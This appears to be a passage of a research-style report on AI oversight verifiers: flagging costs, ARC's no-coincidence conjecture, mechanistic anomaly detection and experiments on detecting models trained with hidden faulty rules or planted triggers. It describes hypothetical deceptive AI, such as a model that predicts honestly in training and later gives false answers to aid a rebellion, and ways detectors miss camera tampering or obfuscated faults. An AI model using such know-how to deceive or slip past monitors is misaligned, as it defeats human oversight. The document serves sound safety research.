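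Flagging everything also discards the information the detector provides. It makes sense only if even the most innocent-looking action has a probability of harm above the threshold. In the worked example, the checker passes 99.5 million actions, 10 of them harmful. Flagging those as well would add nearly 10 million false alarms for each additional harmful action caught, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than that many false alarms. In the bell-curve model, flagging everything is never worthwhile if the harm from a miss is finite, because some actions always look innocent enough to pass. Even when a miss is as bad as 10 billion false alarms, the best policy passes 38% of actions.

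The cost rule assumes that flagging a harmful action prevents the harm. If flags instead go to people who can review 1,000 a day, flagging all 100 million actions leaves them with a random sample, in which they would find about one harmful action every 1,000 days. Under the stricter threshold described earlier, they would see 34 harmful actions a day. With fixed review capacity, a very high cost of a miss is therefore a reason to flag fewer actions. If flags block actions outright, flagging everything has the same effect as switching the agents off. That may be right for some systems, but a developer can do it without a verifier, and C_fa would have to include the loss of all the agents' useful work.

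The argument works as stated in one situation. Elkan points out that if labelling a harmless case as positive costs no more than labelling it correctly, the best policy is to label everything positive. Logging every action comes close to meeting this condition, because storage is cheap and nobody has to respond.

A high cost per miss is a better argument for improving the detector. With the figures just used (100 million actions a day, one in a million harmful, $1 per false alarm and $1 million per miss), flagging everything costs about $100 million a day, and so does flagging nothing. A detector at its best threshold reduces the total to about $4.6 million with a separation of four standard deviations, and to $1.2 million with five.

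## No-coincidence verifiers: a formal design with one-sided error

Moving a detector's threshold only trades one error for the other. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has conjectured that a different kind of verifier exists for logic circuits, which are far simpler than AI models. It would recognise every circuit with a certain very surprising property and make mistakes only about circuits without it. Nobody has built this verifier, but the conjecture is precise enough to show what one-sided error does and doesn't guarantee.

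### From coincidence to structure

Mathematicians often believe statements that nobody has proved. For instance, most expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that such beliefs rest on the principle that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, there would have to be a reason for the excess. Nobody has seen any sign of one, so mathematicians expect 10%.

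The reason doesn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in one sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. As the Alignment Research Center notes, mathematicians have an informal argument for why this happens, but in early 2025 the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

ARC turned the principle into a statement about reversible circuits. A circuit passes a string of bits through layers of small gates, and it is reversible if every gate gives different outputs for different inputs. The circuits in the conjecture map 3*n* bits to 3*n* bits. A circuit has property P if no input that ends in *n* zeros produces an output that ends in *n* zeros.

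The verifier, V, receives a circuit and an advice string, which is a hint about the circuit. It has to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The conjecture is that some V meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with P, there is an advice string of polynomial length that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

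For example, a circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns an input that ends in zeros into an output that ends in ones. The advice could point out that each wire carries a single NOT gate, which V can easily check. To make a random circuit, ARC suggests stacking *n*² layers. Each layer divides the 3*n* wires at random among *n* gates, and each gate is a random choice from the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

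ARC arrived at this odd-looking property after simpler ones failed. Its first candidate was "the circuit outputs 1 on every input". Deep random circuits often have constant outputs, so this is no coincidence, and V could try a few random inputs without any advice. Trying inputs doesn't work for P, because in a typical circuit that lacks P, only about one in 2^*n* of the inputs that end in *n* zeros is a counterexample, or one in 10^30 for *n* = 100.

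### How unlikely the property is

Suppose a circuit scrambles its inputs completely at random. An input that ends in *n* zeros has 2*n* free bits, so there are 2^(2*n*) such inputs. Each has a chance of 2^(−*n*) of producing an output that ends in *n* zeros, and these chances are nearly independent. The probability that none of the inputs does so is

(1 − 2^(−*n*))^(2^(2*n*)) = [(1 − 2^(−*n*))^(2^*n*)]^(2^*n*) ≈ (1/e)^(2^*n*) = e^(−2^*n*),

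because (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* approaches 1/e as *k* grows.

For *n* = 20, this is about 1 in 10^455,000. ARC's recipe can produce fewer than 10^70,000 different circuits of that size, so not even one of them should have P by chance. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the center, explains that ARC chose the property for this reason. A property that was merely unlikely in a single random circuit would still occur by chance somewhere among so many circuits.

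Yet circuits with P exist, including the one that flips every bit. The calculation leaves them out because it treats a circuit as a truly random scrambling, which real circuits only approximate. ARC infers that any circuit with P has it because of some special structure. The conjecture adds that a short hint can always describe enough of that structure for V to accept the circuit.

### Why 99% and not 100%

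One input that breaks the rule shows that a circuit lacks P, and V can check that input by running the circuit once. Showing that a circuit has P looks much harder, because the claim covers 2^(2*n*) inputs. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class in which every "no" answer has one. Deciding whether a circuit has P is among the hardest problems in coNP.

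ARC shows this by translating any circuit C, with *n* input bits and one output bit, into a reversible circuit C′. C′ takes three blocks of *n* bits, *x*, *y* and *z*, and never changes *x* or *y*. If C outputs 1 on *x*, C′ also leaves *z* unchanged, and if C outputs 0, C′ flips every bit of *z*. When *z* is all zeros, the output of C′ therefore ends in *n* zeros exactly when C outputs 1 on *x*. So C′ has P if and only if C outputs 0 on every input, that is, if C is unsatisfiable. (ARC's footnote mistakenly has "satisfiable" here.) Recognising unsatisfiable circuits is among the hardest problems in coNP.

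If V accepted every circuit with P and no others, its advice strings would be short certificates for one of the hardest problems in coNP, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, such a V exists. Most complexity theorists and the Alignment Research Center believe that the two classes differ.

Allowing mistakes on 1% of random circuits makes V's task much easier, because V only has to find some non-random feature that could give the circuit P, rather than determine whether the circuit has P. For example, V could count the gates of each type and accept immediately if the proportions were far from those of a random circuit.

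### Wrong acceptances that V can't avoid

ARC gives an example of a structure that should force V into mistakes. Consider a circuit that leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n* with no discernible pattern. The first *n* bits no longer affect whether the output ends in zeros, so only the *n* free bits in the middle matter. That leaves 2^*n* cases instead of 2^(2*n*), each with the same 2^(−*n*) chance of breaking the rule. The chance that the circuit has P is then

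(1 − 2^(−*n*))^(2^*n*) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%.

V has to accept every circuit in this 37%. No further visible structure separates them from the other 63%, and for *n* = 100, checking every case would take about 10^30 runs of the circuit. ARC concludes that the untouched bits alone should be enough for V to accept, which means V also accepts the 63% that lack P. The conjecture allows these errors because a random circuit almost never leaves *n* of its bits untouched.

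### Are these false alarms or misses?

ARC's post doesn't classify the mistakes this way. The answer below is an inference from the definition and depends on what P stands for.

Suppose first that P is a fault. For instance, if outputs ending in *n* zeros were shutdown signals, a circuit with P would never shut down when it should. V then flags a circuit by accepting it, and the circuits it wrongly accepts are false alarms. Neyman's remark about circuits that V "doesn't flag" fits this reading.

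Now suppose that outputs ending in *n* zeros are harmful. A circuit with P never produces one, so accepting a circuit means passing it as safe, and the same mistakes are misses. Among the circuits that leave their first *n* bits unchanged, 63% would produce a harmful output on some input, and V would pass them all.

| | P is a fault | P means "never produces a bad output" |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance is | A flag | A pass |
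| A wrong acceptance is | A false alarm | A miss |
| With the right advice, V never makes | A miss | A false alarm |
| If nobody finds the advice, the result can be | A miss | A false alarm |

The second reading is closer to what a developer usually wants to know about a model. It is also closer to the wider plan of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a June 2026 essay by Michael Winer, describes that plan as estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe and training the model until the estimate is low enough. On this reading, however, V rules out false alarms but allows misses, which are more serious. A developer who mainly fears misses would need a verifier that errs the other way, such as Scrivens's gate, which passes only what it can prove safe.

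### What the 1% measures

The 1% is an average over circuits with randomly chosen gates, so it is not a false-alarm rate for deployed models. Training gives those models a great deal of structure. ARC starts from the observation that a trained network predicts its training data far better than a random network does.

Applied to AI models, the conjecture would allow a verifier that accepted every trained model, harmful or not, because trained models make up a negligible share of random ones. If acceptance counts as a flag, that verifier would have a false-alarm rate of 100% in use. Every harmless model would have benign structure, and the conjecture would not require V to distinguish it from dangerous structure.

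An acceptance isn't trustworthy among random circuits either, even if V accepts only 1% of them. Almost none of them has P, so almost all of those acceptances are wrong.

The exact number isn't very important to the Alignment Research Center, which describes 99% as a "kind-of lazy" way to avoid further complications. It suspects that the share of wrong acceptances could be exponentially small in *n*, and that V could meet any chosen limit on that share if it were allowed longer advice or more running time for stricter limits.

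### When nobody finds the advice

The conjecture concerns only whether advice exists, not whether anyone can find it. Advice of just 1,000 bits could be any of about 10^301 strings, too many to try one by one. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the circuit lacks P, since the searchers may have missed the right advice.

A failed search is weaker evidence against P when searches rarely find the advice for circuits that have P. Suppose P is a fault and a search finds the advice for one faulty circuit in five. The other four look the same as a circuit with no fault, so a failed search lowers the odds of a fault by a fifth at most. Odds of 1 in 1,000 before the search would still be about 1 in 1,250 afterwards.

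Someone who has planted a fault can also make the advice harder to find. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe a strong form of obfuscation is possible, which rewrites a program so that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. The person who obfuscated a circuit this way could still supply advice, perhaps by revealing the original design and each step of the obfuscation. An inspector with only the finished circuit might have no feasible way to reconstruct that advice.

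ARC plans to address this by watching a model's training, recording structure as it forms and converting the records into advice. According to Winer, ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

### A working example: tests for prime numbers

Some tests for prime numbers that computers run every day have the same one-sided error as V. The simplest uses Fermat's little theorem, which states that if *N* is prime and *a* is any whole number from 1 to *N* − 1, then dividing *a*^(*N* − 1) by *N* leaves a remainder of 1. The test computes this remainder for a chosen base *a*. Any result other than 1 proves that *N* is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors. The test therefore never rejects a prime, but it does accept some composite numbers. For example, 341 is 11 × 31, yet the test accepts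 it with base 2 because the remainder is 1. With base 3 the remainder is 56, so the test rejects it.

Trying more bases works for 341 but can fail for Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass with every base sharing no factor with them. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17, which passes with 320 of its 560 possible bases. If all the prime factors of a Carmichael number are large, it passes with almost every base, so repeating the test is unlikely to show that it is composite.

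Carmichael numbers are rare, with only 246,683 below 10^16, or about one in 40 billion. Random testing will practically never turn one up, but someone who wants to get a composite number past the test can choose one every time. The 1% in ARC's conjecture has the same weakness, since an average over random circuits guarantees nothing about a circuit that someone has chosen or trained.

The Miller–Rabin test fixes this by examining more of the calculation. It writes *N* − 1 as 2^*s* × *d*, where *d* is odd, then computes the remainder of *a*^*d* on division by *N* and squares it repeatedly, taking the remainder each time. If *N* is prime, the only remainders whose square gives 1 are 1 and *N* − 1. For 561 and base 2, the successive remainders are 263, 166, 67 and 1. The 1 comes from squaring 67, which would be impossible if 561 were prime.

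For any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the bases pass this test. With *k* randomly chosen bases, the chance of wrongly accepting a composite is at most 1 in 4^*k*, which is less than one in a million after 10 rounds and less than one in a trillion after 20. The bound holds even if an adversary chose the number, because the tester picks the bases afterwards. Primes pass every round, so adding rounds makes wrong acceptances less likely without causing any prime to be rejected.

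Repetition can't help V in the same way, because V makes no random choices. If an advice string leads V to wrongly accept a circuit, the same string will do so every time.

### Amplification

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (De Bona, 2025) proposes running V on a second circuit made from the first, which may be a substitute for repetition. A wrongly accepted circuit has a short certificate of the error, consisting of the advice that made V accept it and an input that shows it lacks P. Recognising such circuits is therefore an NP problem. Recognising circuits that lack P is as hard as any NP problem, so there is an efficient translation *f* such that *f*(C) lacks P exactly when V can wrongly accept C.

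The new verifier asks for advice about both C and *f*(C), and accepts C only if V accepts both.

- If C has P, it isn't wrongly accepted, so *f*(C) has P too. With the right advice V accepts both circuits, and the new verifier still accepts everything it should.
- If C lacks P but V can wrongly accept it, *f*(C) also lacks P. The new verifier accepts C only if V makes a second mistake, on *f*(C).

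If the second check removes at least a fraction δ of the wrong acceptances, their rate falls from 1% to at most 1% × (1 − δ). After *m* rounds, the rate is at most 1% × (1 − δ)^*m*.

The difficulty is showing that δ is greater than zero. V is wrong about only 1% of random circuits, but *f*(C) isn't random. The translation might leave the same pattern in every circuit it produces, and V might always accept circuits with that pattern. De Bona therefore has to assume that this doesn't happen, and suggests in support that a translation could go through some other problem first, which would probably remove such patterns.

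Amplification also takes an enormous amount of computation. If each round removes half of the wrong acceptances, cutting their rate from 1% to 0.01% takes seven rounds. If the translation squares the size of a circuit, the exponent in the bound on V's running time doubles each round, so after seven rounds it is 128 times as large. If each round removes only 10% of the wrong acceptances, the same improvement takes 44 rounds and multiplies the exponent by about 18 trillion. The running time is still polynomial, but no computer could run the verifier.

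De Bona had also considered a stronger assumption that might make the required resources grow only in proportion to the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the rate of wrong acceptances. A researcher at the center replied that the conjecture would then imply that NP equals coNP, and doubted that anyone could establish such a strong link so easily. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so a verifier could efficiently push ε below one divided by their number, leaving no wrong acceptances. De Bona answered that the efficient version also needs every round's translation to stay equally efficient, and conceded that this was optimistic.

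### A version for neural networks

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) moved the question closer to AI by replacing random circuits with neural networks with random weights. To calculate how unlikely a property is, Dunbar and Aaronson need a network's outputs on different inputs to be nearly independent, which is not true of all random networks.

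Each layer changes the correlation between the network's responses to two inputs, and the change depends on the activation function, the simple non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. Dunbar and Aaronson show that in very wide networks this correlation shrinks towards zero with depth if the activation function averages zero over bell-curve inputs, and otherwise settles above zero. The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.4, so in a deep ReLU network the responses to different inputs become more and more alike. The S-shaped function tanh averages zero, as does ReLU with its average subtracted, so deep networks using either one give nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs.

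Their version of the conjecture uses tanh networks with *n* inputs and *n* outputs. The surprising property is that no input made up of 1s and −1s makes every output negative. As before, V must accept every network with the property when given the right advice, and must reject 99% of random networks whatever advice it gets.

But the property as defined isn't rare enough. There are 2^*n* such inputs, and each has a 2^(−*n*) chance of making all *n* outputs negative, so on average one input does. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 1/e of random networks, or 37%, have the property. V can't accept all of these and also reject 99% of random networks. Restricting the property to half of the outputs would fix the definition by lowering the probability to about e^(−2^(*n*/2)).

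Even that figure would be less well supported than ARC's. Other researchers have proved that the dependence between outputs of random reversible circuits is exponentially small. For neural networks, Dunbar and Aaronson could show only that it is polynomially small, and reducing it further may require exponentially wide networks. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true. Even if it is, it concerns random networks, so it wouldn't give a false-alarm rate for trained ones.

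### Arguments for and against

ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think its conjecture is false. One critic, commenting on ARC's post, argued that most true mathematical statements have no explanation shorter than checking them. For example, if a simple program happens to stop after exactly 100 steps, there may be no further explanation.

Hilton replied that such facts aren't outrageous coincidences. Ten bits can describe 1,024 programs, so if 1% of programs behave in some way by chance, about ten of these will, and there needn't be a reason why any of them does. Property P is different because chance shouldn't produce it in any circuit. The critic also pointed out that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and Hilton answered that a reason can be an informal argument.

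These replies deal with the everyday counterexamples, but they don't establish the conjecture. Even if every circuit with P has it for a reason, the reason might be too long to write down or too hard for V to check.

ARC has some evidence for the conjecture. Its researchers sampled small circuits that have P, and Neyman reports that the structure responsible was obvious at a glance. But small circuits have little room for complicated structure, and the conjecture is about what happens as circuits grow.

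The Alignment Research Center has also proved a no-coincidence principle in a simpler setting, a random graph with three groups of *n* points. Each possible line between points in different groups is drawn with a probability of about 1/√*n*. With 10,000 points in each group, the graph has about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand, so ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC proved that for large enough graphs, some verifier accepts every graph with such an excess when given suitable advice, while the chance that any advice exists that would make it accept a random graph tends to zero. The verifier runs in linear time, which is not enough to count the triangles. ARC found the result relatively uninteresting because these graphs are too simple to have the variety of structure that circuits can.

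Proving or refuting the full conjecture may be very difficult. If NP equals coNP, a perfect V exists and the conjecture is true. A refutation would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, which would also settle the P versus NP problem. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. It still thinks researchers could find a specific V that probably works.

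A proof of the conjecture might also be uninformative. The definition doesn't require an advice string to describe a circuit's structure, so a cleverly designed V might meet both conditions without using explanations. ARC says it would revise the conjecture in that case.

### Status in late 2026

Searches up to early December 2026 found neither a proof nor a refutation of the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated it in 2023 and published it in early 2025. By then, ARC had not worked on it directly for a while. None of the posts on ARC's front page in mid-November 2026 settled it.

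*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports a counterexample to a different ARC conjecture. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, and it was checked in the proof language Lean. ARC's matching sampling principle holds that analysing how a program works can estimate its average output at least as well as running it on random inputs. ARC had conjectured that the analysis could always do strictly better, which the counterexample disproves. Hilton and colleagues regard this as only a small setback for the principle and for ARC's research as a whole.

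ARC wants explanations of trained networks partly so that it can detect when a model produces an output for an unusual reason. Its belief that such explanations exist rests on the same intuition as the no-coincidence conjecture. ARC says it may lose faith in that belief and change its research direction if the conjecture proves false for reasons beyond its wording.

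## Mechanistic anomaly detection: separating the unfamiliar from the dangerous

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way to catch a model that produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. A developer collects cases they trust, explains how the model's internal workings produce its outputs in those cases, and flags any new case that the explanation doesn't cover. The method needs no list of possible faults, so in principle it could catch misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. But it also tends to flag harmless cases just because they are new, and nobody has found a reliable way to prevent this.

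### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano set out the idea of mechanistic anomaly detection in a 2022 essay for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Suppose a diamond sits in a vault and a model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. The owner uses these predictions to choose between plans for guarding the diamond. The detector has to distinguish a plan that keeps the diamond safe from one that lets a thief take it and doctor the cameras, even when both lead to the same predicted pictures.

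1. The owner collects trusted cases, in which the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera and the diamond really does stay in the vault.
2. The owner, or more likely an algorithm, explains the predictions. They follow a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, the cameras agree from every angle and nothing changes between frames. The explanation has to derive this pattern from the model's weights and inputs. For example, the model may represent the diamond as a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light the same way in every frame.
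3. When the model predicts in a new case that the diamond will appear safe, the detector checks whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the pictures stay the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The original explanation for the unchanged pictures relied on the diamond's atoms staying in place. That explanation no longer applies, so the detector flags the case.

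Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, which flags unusual inputs, a mechanistic one flags unusual processing inside the model, so it should pass a strange input that the model handles in the usual way. However, the method depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have in 2022 and was still working on in 2026.

### How the rule treats rare reasons

Christiano's rule allows for a model that has many reasons for the same prediction, and for a trusted set that includes a few cases of tampering. The owner chooses a number ε larger than the share of trusted cases that tampering could account for. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases is "plausibly good", and the detector flags a new case if some plausibly good set fails to explain it. If each case has a single reason, the detector flags every case whose reason accounts for at most ε of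 the trusted cases.

Here is an invented example with ε = 0.1%:

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Verdict on a new case of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | Correct pass |
| The lock stops a thief | 4.94% | Correct pass |
| A dog scares a thief away | 0.05% | False alarm |
| A thief doctors the cameras | 0.01% | Correct flag |

Lowering ε to 0.02% would stop the detector from flagging the dog and still catch the tampering. Lowering ε stops working when honest reasons are as rare as tampering. In Christiano's extreme case, a billion honest reasons are equally common and ε is one in a billion, so the detector can't distinguish any of them from tampering. Christiano considered this kind of false alarm "extremely manageable", either by making ε small enough or by having the AI choose plans whose reasons occur in their usual proportions.

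### Honest actions that are new

No value of ε helps with an honest reason that never occurred in the trusted cases, because its share of those cases is zero. If nobody tried to rob the vault while the owner was collecting trusted cases, the detector may treat the first clever defence against a robber the same way it treats tampering. Christiano called this a more severe problem.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a critique by former ARC researcher Matolcsi (2025), gives the example of an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. The cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there, but nothing like this happened in the trusted cases. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would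 cover the nanobot battle and still exclude tampering.

Others at ARC agreed that such events would cause false alarms but disagreed about how often. Matolcsi expected a false alarm whenever a robber used a somewhat different drill, while colleagues thought only something more outlandish would cause one. Nobody could settle the question because there was no working algorithm to test.

How often unfamiliar actions occur determines whether the detector is usable. Christiano suggested that in some applications a developer could flag everything unfamiliar for human review. In the earlier example of 100 million actions and 1,000 reviews a day, that works only if at most about one action in 100,000 is unfamiliar. An agent that people use for new kinds of work would probably exceed that rate.

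In his reply to Matolcsi, Hilton listed false alarms among the objections that concerned him most. He said that Christiano still thought ARC could resolve them, but that ARC's more limited short-term goal was a formal theory of explanations good enough to apply to neural networks. Hilton expected such a theory to be useful even if the plans for anomaly detection changed. He therefore defended the research programme without answering the objection about false alarms.

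### A narrow or a broad "usual reason"

ARC also hoped to catch models that behave well in training only so they can misbehave later. Christiano imagines a video-prediction model whose real goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. During training, it predicts accurately to survive. Once people rely on it, it gives false answers that help a robot rebellion.

A developer could define the usual reason for the model's answers narrowly, as a particular way of predicting what the video will show. The detector would then flag the false answers, but it might also flag honest answers that the model reached in a new way. A broader definition would reduce those false alarms, but one as broad as "the model does whatever leads to the most paperclips" would also cover the betrayal, so the detector would miss it. Matolcsi doubts that a usable definition must exist between these two.

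Christiano hopes that a detector might distinguish training from the rebellion by explaining why the model's answers vary, even though both involve the same parts of the model. In training, the answers vary because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. During the rebellion, they vary with its strategy. Matolcsi objects that the model may already have taken small, unnoticed subversive actions in training. If these made up more than ε of the trusted cases, Christiano's rule would treat them as normal.

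It is similarly difficult to decide what an explanation may take for granted. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and the model contains no deeper reason. Any explanation has to take many such facts for granted. But if it also takes for granted that "the model behaves well when asked to", it can't show why the model behaves well. Hilton eventually agreed with Matolcsi that ARC can't avoid this problem in any realistic application.

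Some pairs of mechanisms may be impossible to tell apart efficiently. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the Fermat test as its best example, since both primes and the rare Carmichael numbers pass it. If keeping a diamond safe and doctoring the camera that watches it were just as hard to tell apart, the detector would miss the tampering.

### Tampering that stops halfway

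Christiano's essay sketches a way to accept new defences without accepting tampering. It uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Any honest defence, however novel, makes both readings look normal by keeping the diamond in place. A thief who has taken the diamond has to fake each reading separately. The detector checks whether the readings agree for the same reason as in the trusted cases, where both depend on the diamond. That explanation also holds for the nanobot battle, but not for the two fakes. The idea can't work with a single sensor, and ARC set it aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

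Matolcsi describes a later proposal for detecting the same difference by deleting some of the AI's actions and using a model to predict what the cameras would then show. The cameras will still agree with each other after half of an honest defence is deleted, even though the thief may escape with the diamond. But deleting half of a tampering plan can leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. The detector flags the plan if any subset of the actions leads to contradictory pictures.

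| What the full plan does | Cameras after deleting half of it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The AI locks the vault | Agree | Correct pass |
| The AI doctors both cameras | Can disagree | Correct flag |
| The AI hires people to doctor the cameras | Probably agree | Miss |
| A thief tries to doctor the cameras and the AI stops it | Can disagree | False alarm |

The false alarm in the last row arises because the AI has to protect every camera from the thief. When half of its actions are deleted, it protects only some of the cameras, the thief doctors the rest, and the pictures conflict, so the AI's honest work looks like tampering. This error would block the AI's defence during an attack. ARC acknowledged the weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote.

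The miss in the third row happens because hiring people either gets the whole job done or doesn't, so deleting part of the plan rarely leaves the tampering half finished. ARC's possible answer was to delete parts of the explanation instead of the actions, since removing "the hired people will doctor the second camera" would bring the contradiction back. But the explanation of an honest defence also contains facts such as gravity being constant, and Matolcsi had no idea whether deleting one of those would produce contradictory pictures too.

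The search could also be slow, since a plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets. Matolcsi worried less about this because he expected that some efficient search would be good enough. He also saw promise in deleting parts of a plan at random or adding noise to a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input), whether or not ARC's theory of explanations succeeds.

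### A slow model that the developer trusts

ARC often works on a simpler version of the problem, in which the developer already has a trustworthy model, T, that gives good answers but is very slow. The developer trains a faster and smarter model, U, to give the same answers, but fears that U will stop doing so once deployed. Here, an anomaly is any case where U's answer differs from the one T would have given. The detector has to find these cases without running T, in about the time U takes to answer.

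This removes the argument over the nanobots, because a flag is a false alarm if U did what T would have done, however strange the situation. The developer still has to find the anomalies, and Matolcsi doubts that having T helps much. He compares a strong chess program with a search that examines every possible continuation. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the program's internal activity to steps of the search. Without such a match, it's unclear how to detect that the program had deliberately played a bad move. The task is even harder if the models can search the web, because the reason they agree then depends partly on what is online.

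### Experiments on "quirky" models

Researchers have tested cruder versions of anomaly detection on real models. These methods record a model's internal activity on trusted cases and flag new cases in which that activity is statistically unusual, without needing a theory of explanations.

In the EleutherAI study *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a question came with an "Alice-like" name and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it came with a "Bob-like" name. They trained anomaly detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with 12 new names of each kind, so even the normal test cases were unfamiliar. A good detector had to react only to the faulty rule and ignore the new names and harder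 questions.

Many detectors used the model's activations. One measured how far a case lay from the average trusted case, giving more weight to directions in which trusted cases varied little. Another compared how isolated a case was with how isolated its neighbours were. Others estimated how much each part of the model affected the answer, or tested whether rephrasing the question changed that answer.

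The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen Bob case looks more anomalous than a randomly chosen Alice case. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
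| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Three of the detectors' low scores on Llama are weak evidence about how well they work. On the hemispheres, implication and science questions, Llama never properly learned to treat Bob differently, so there was no odd behaviour to find. It did learn to do so on populations and sentiment, and the detectors still performed poorly there.

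The best detectors that used only trusted data averaged 0.85 across tasks on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. In the bell-curve model from the first section, a detector scoring 0.85 must flag about 43% of harmless cases to miss only 10% of anomalous ones, and even one scoring 0.99 would flag about 2%. A detector that also used the unlabelled test cases averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, but a developer can't use that approach to catch an anomaly the first time it occurs.

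Trying more kinds of detector didn't help much, because most of them separated inputs in the same way. The scores of the two activation detectors described above had a correlation of 0.97. Both worked when the model's activations for Alice and Bob formed clearly separate groups, and no detector did well when the groups overlapped heavily. Detectors based on the influence of each part of the model were more independent, but simply combining them with activation detectors didn't improve results.

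Harmless differences between the trusted and test cases may have caused some of the failures. Among the science questions, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy ones and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so an honest model would behave very differently in the test. This imbalance can't fully explain the failures, because the population questions had a similar one and detectors did well on them with Mistral.

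A detector could also score highly without having found bad behaviour. In an earlier version of the task, every normal question carried the name Alice and every anomalous one the name Bob. Detectors generally did better on that version, which suggests that they were partly reacting to the unfamiliar name. Even when the task used many names, they distinguished Alice's questions from Bob's on modular addition in Mistral, although Mistral had barely learned to answer the two differently. They also scored about as well on questions where Bob's rule gave the right answer. If only wrong answers count as harmful, the flags on those questions were false alarms.

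Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake but need to improve before high-stakes use. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

A newer method measures how far a set of trusted examples can account for a model's output, and treats an output they can't account for as a sign of an anomaly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an average score of 0.93 on image models with planted triggers, against 0.83 for the next best method. The score measures overall effectiveness as a defence, so it doesn't give the false-alarm rate. The method also beat earlier ones on several kinds of planted trigger in language models, including models altered to hide them. Preliminary tests suggest that it can also detect inputs unlike the training data. The paper presents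 this as a strength, but in a safety verifier it would cause false alarms whenever those inputs are harmless.

### ARC's move to estimating rare events

ARC now puts most of its effort into a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is low. In *ARC progress update*, Eric Neyman (2025) describes the plan as starting with a catastrophe detector, perhaps a team of AI models that investigates each output and labels it catastrophic or not. Because the detector looks for catastrophes rather than departures from normal, a harmless nanobot battle would raise no alarm as long as the detector labelled it correctly.

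Running the model on many random inputs doesn't give a usable estimate of the probability of a very rare catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing even one catastrophe would take about 10^18 random trials. Someone who could identify the three conditions inside the model could estimate each one's probability with about a million trials, then multiply the results.

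*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) reports an early test on small language models. The rare event was the model favouring one particular word, which had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that looked inside the model beat random sampling, but methods that searched for inputs likely to trigger the event did better still. Hilton expects such searches to fail against a capable model that misbehaves only when it believes the year is 2032, because the model might recognise any fake evidence of the date.

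In 2026 ARC beat random sampling on simple networks with random weights. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, its algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could measure, with an error below 30%. But the algorithm relies on the weights being random and doesn't track the structure that training creates. ARC's *AlgZoo* says that even matching sampling on one trained model with 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough".

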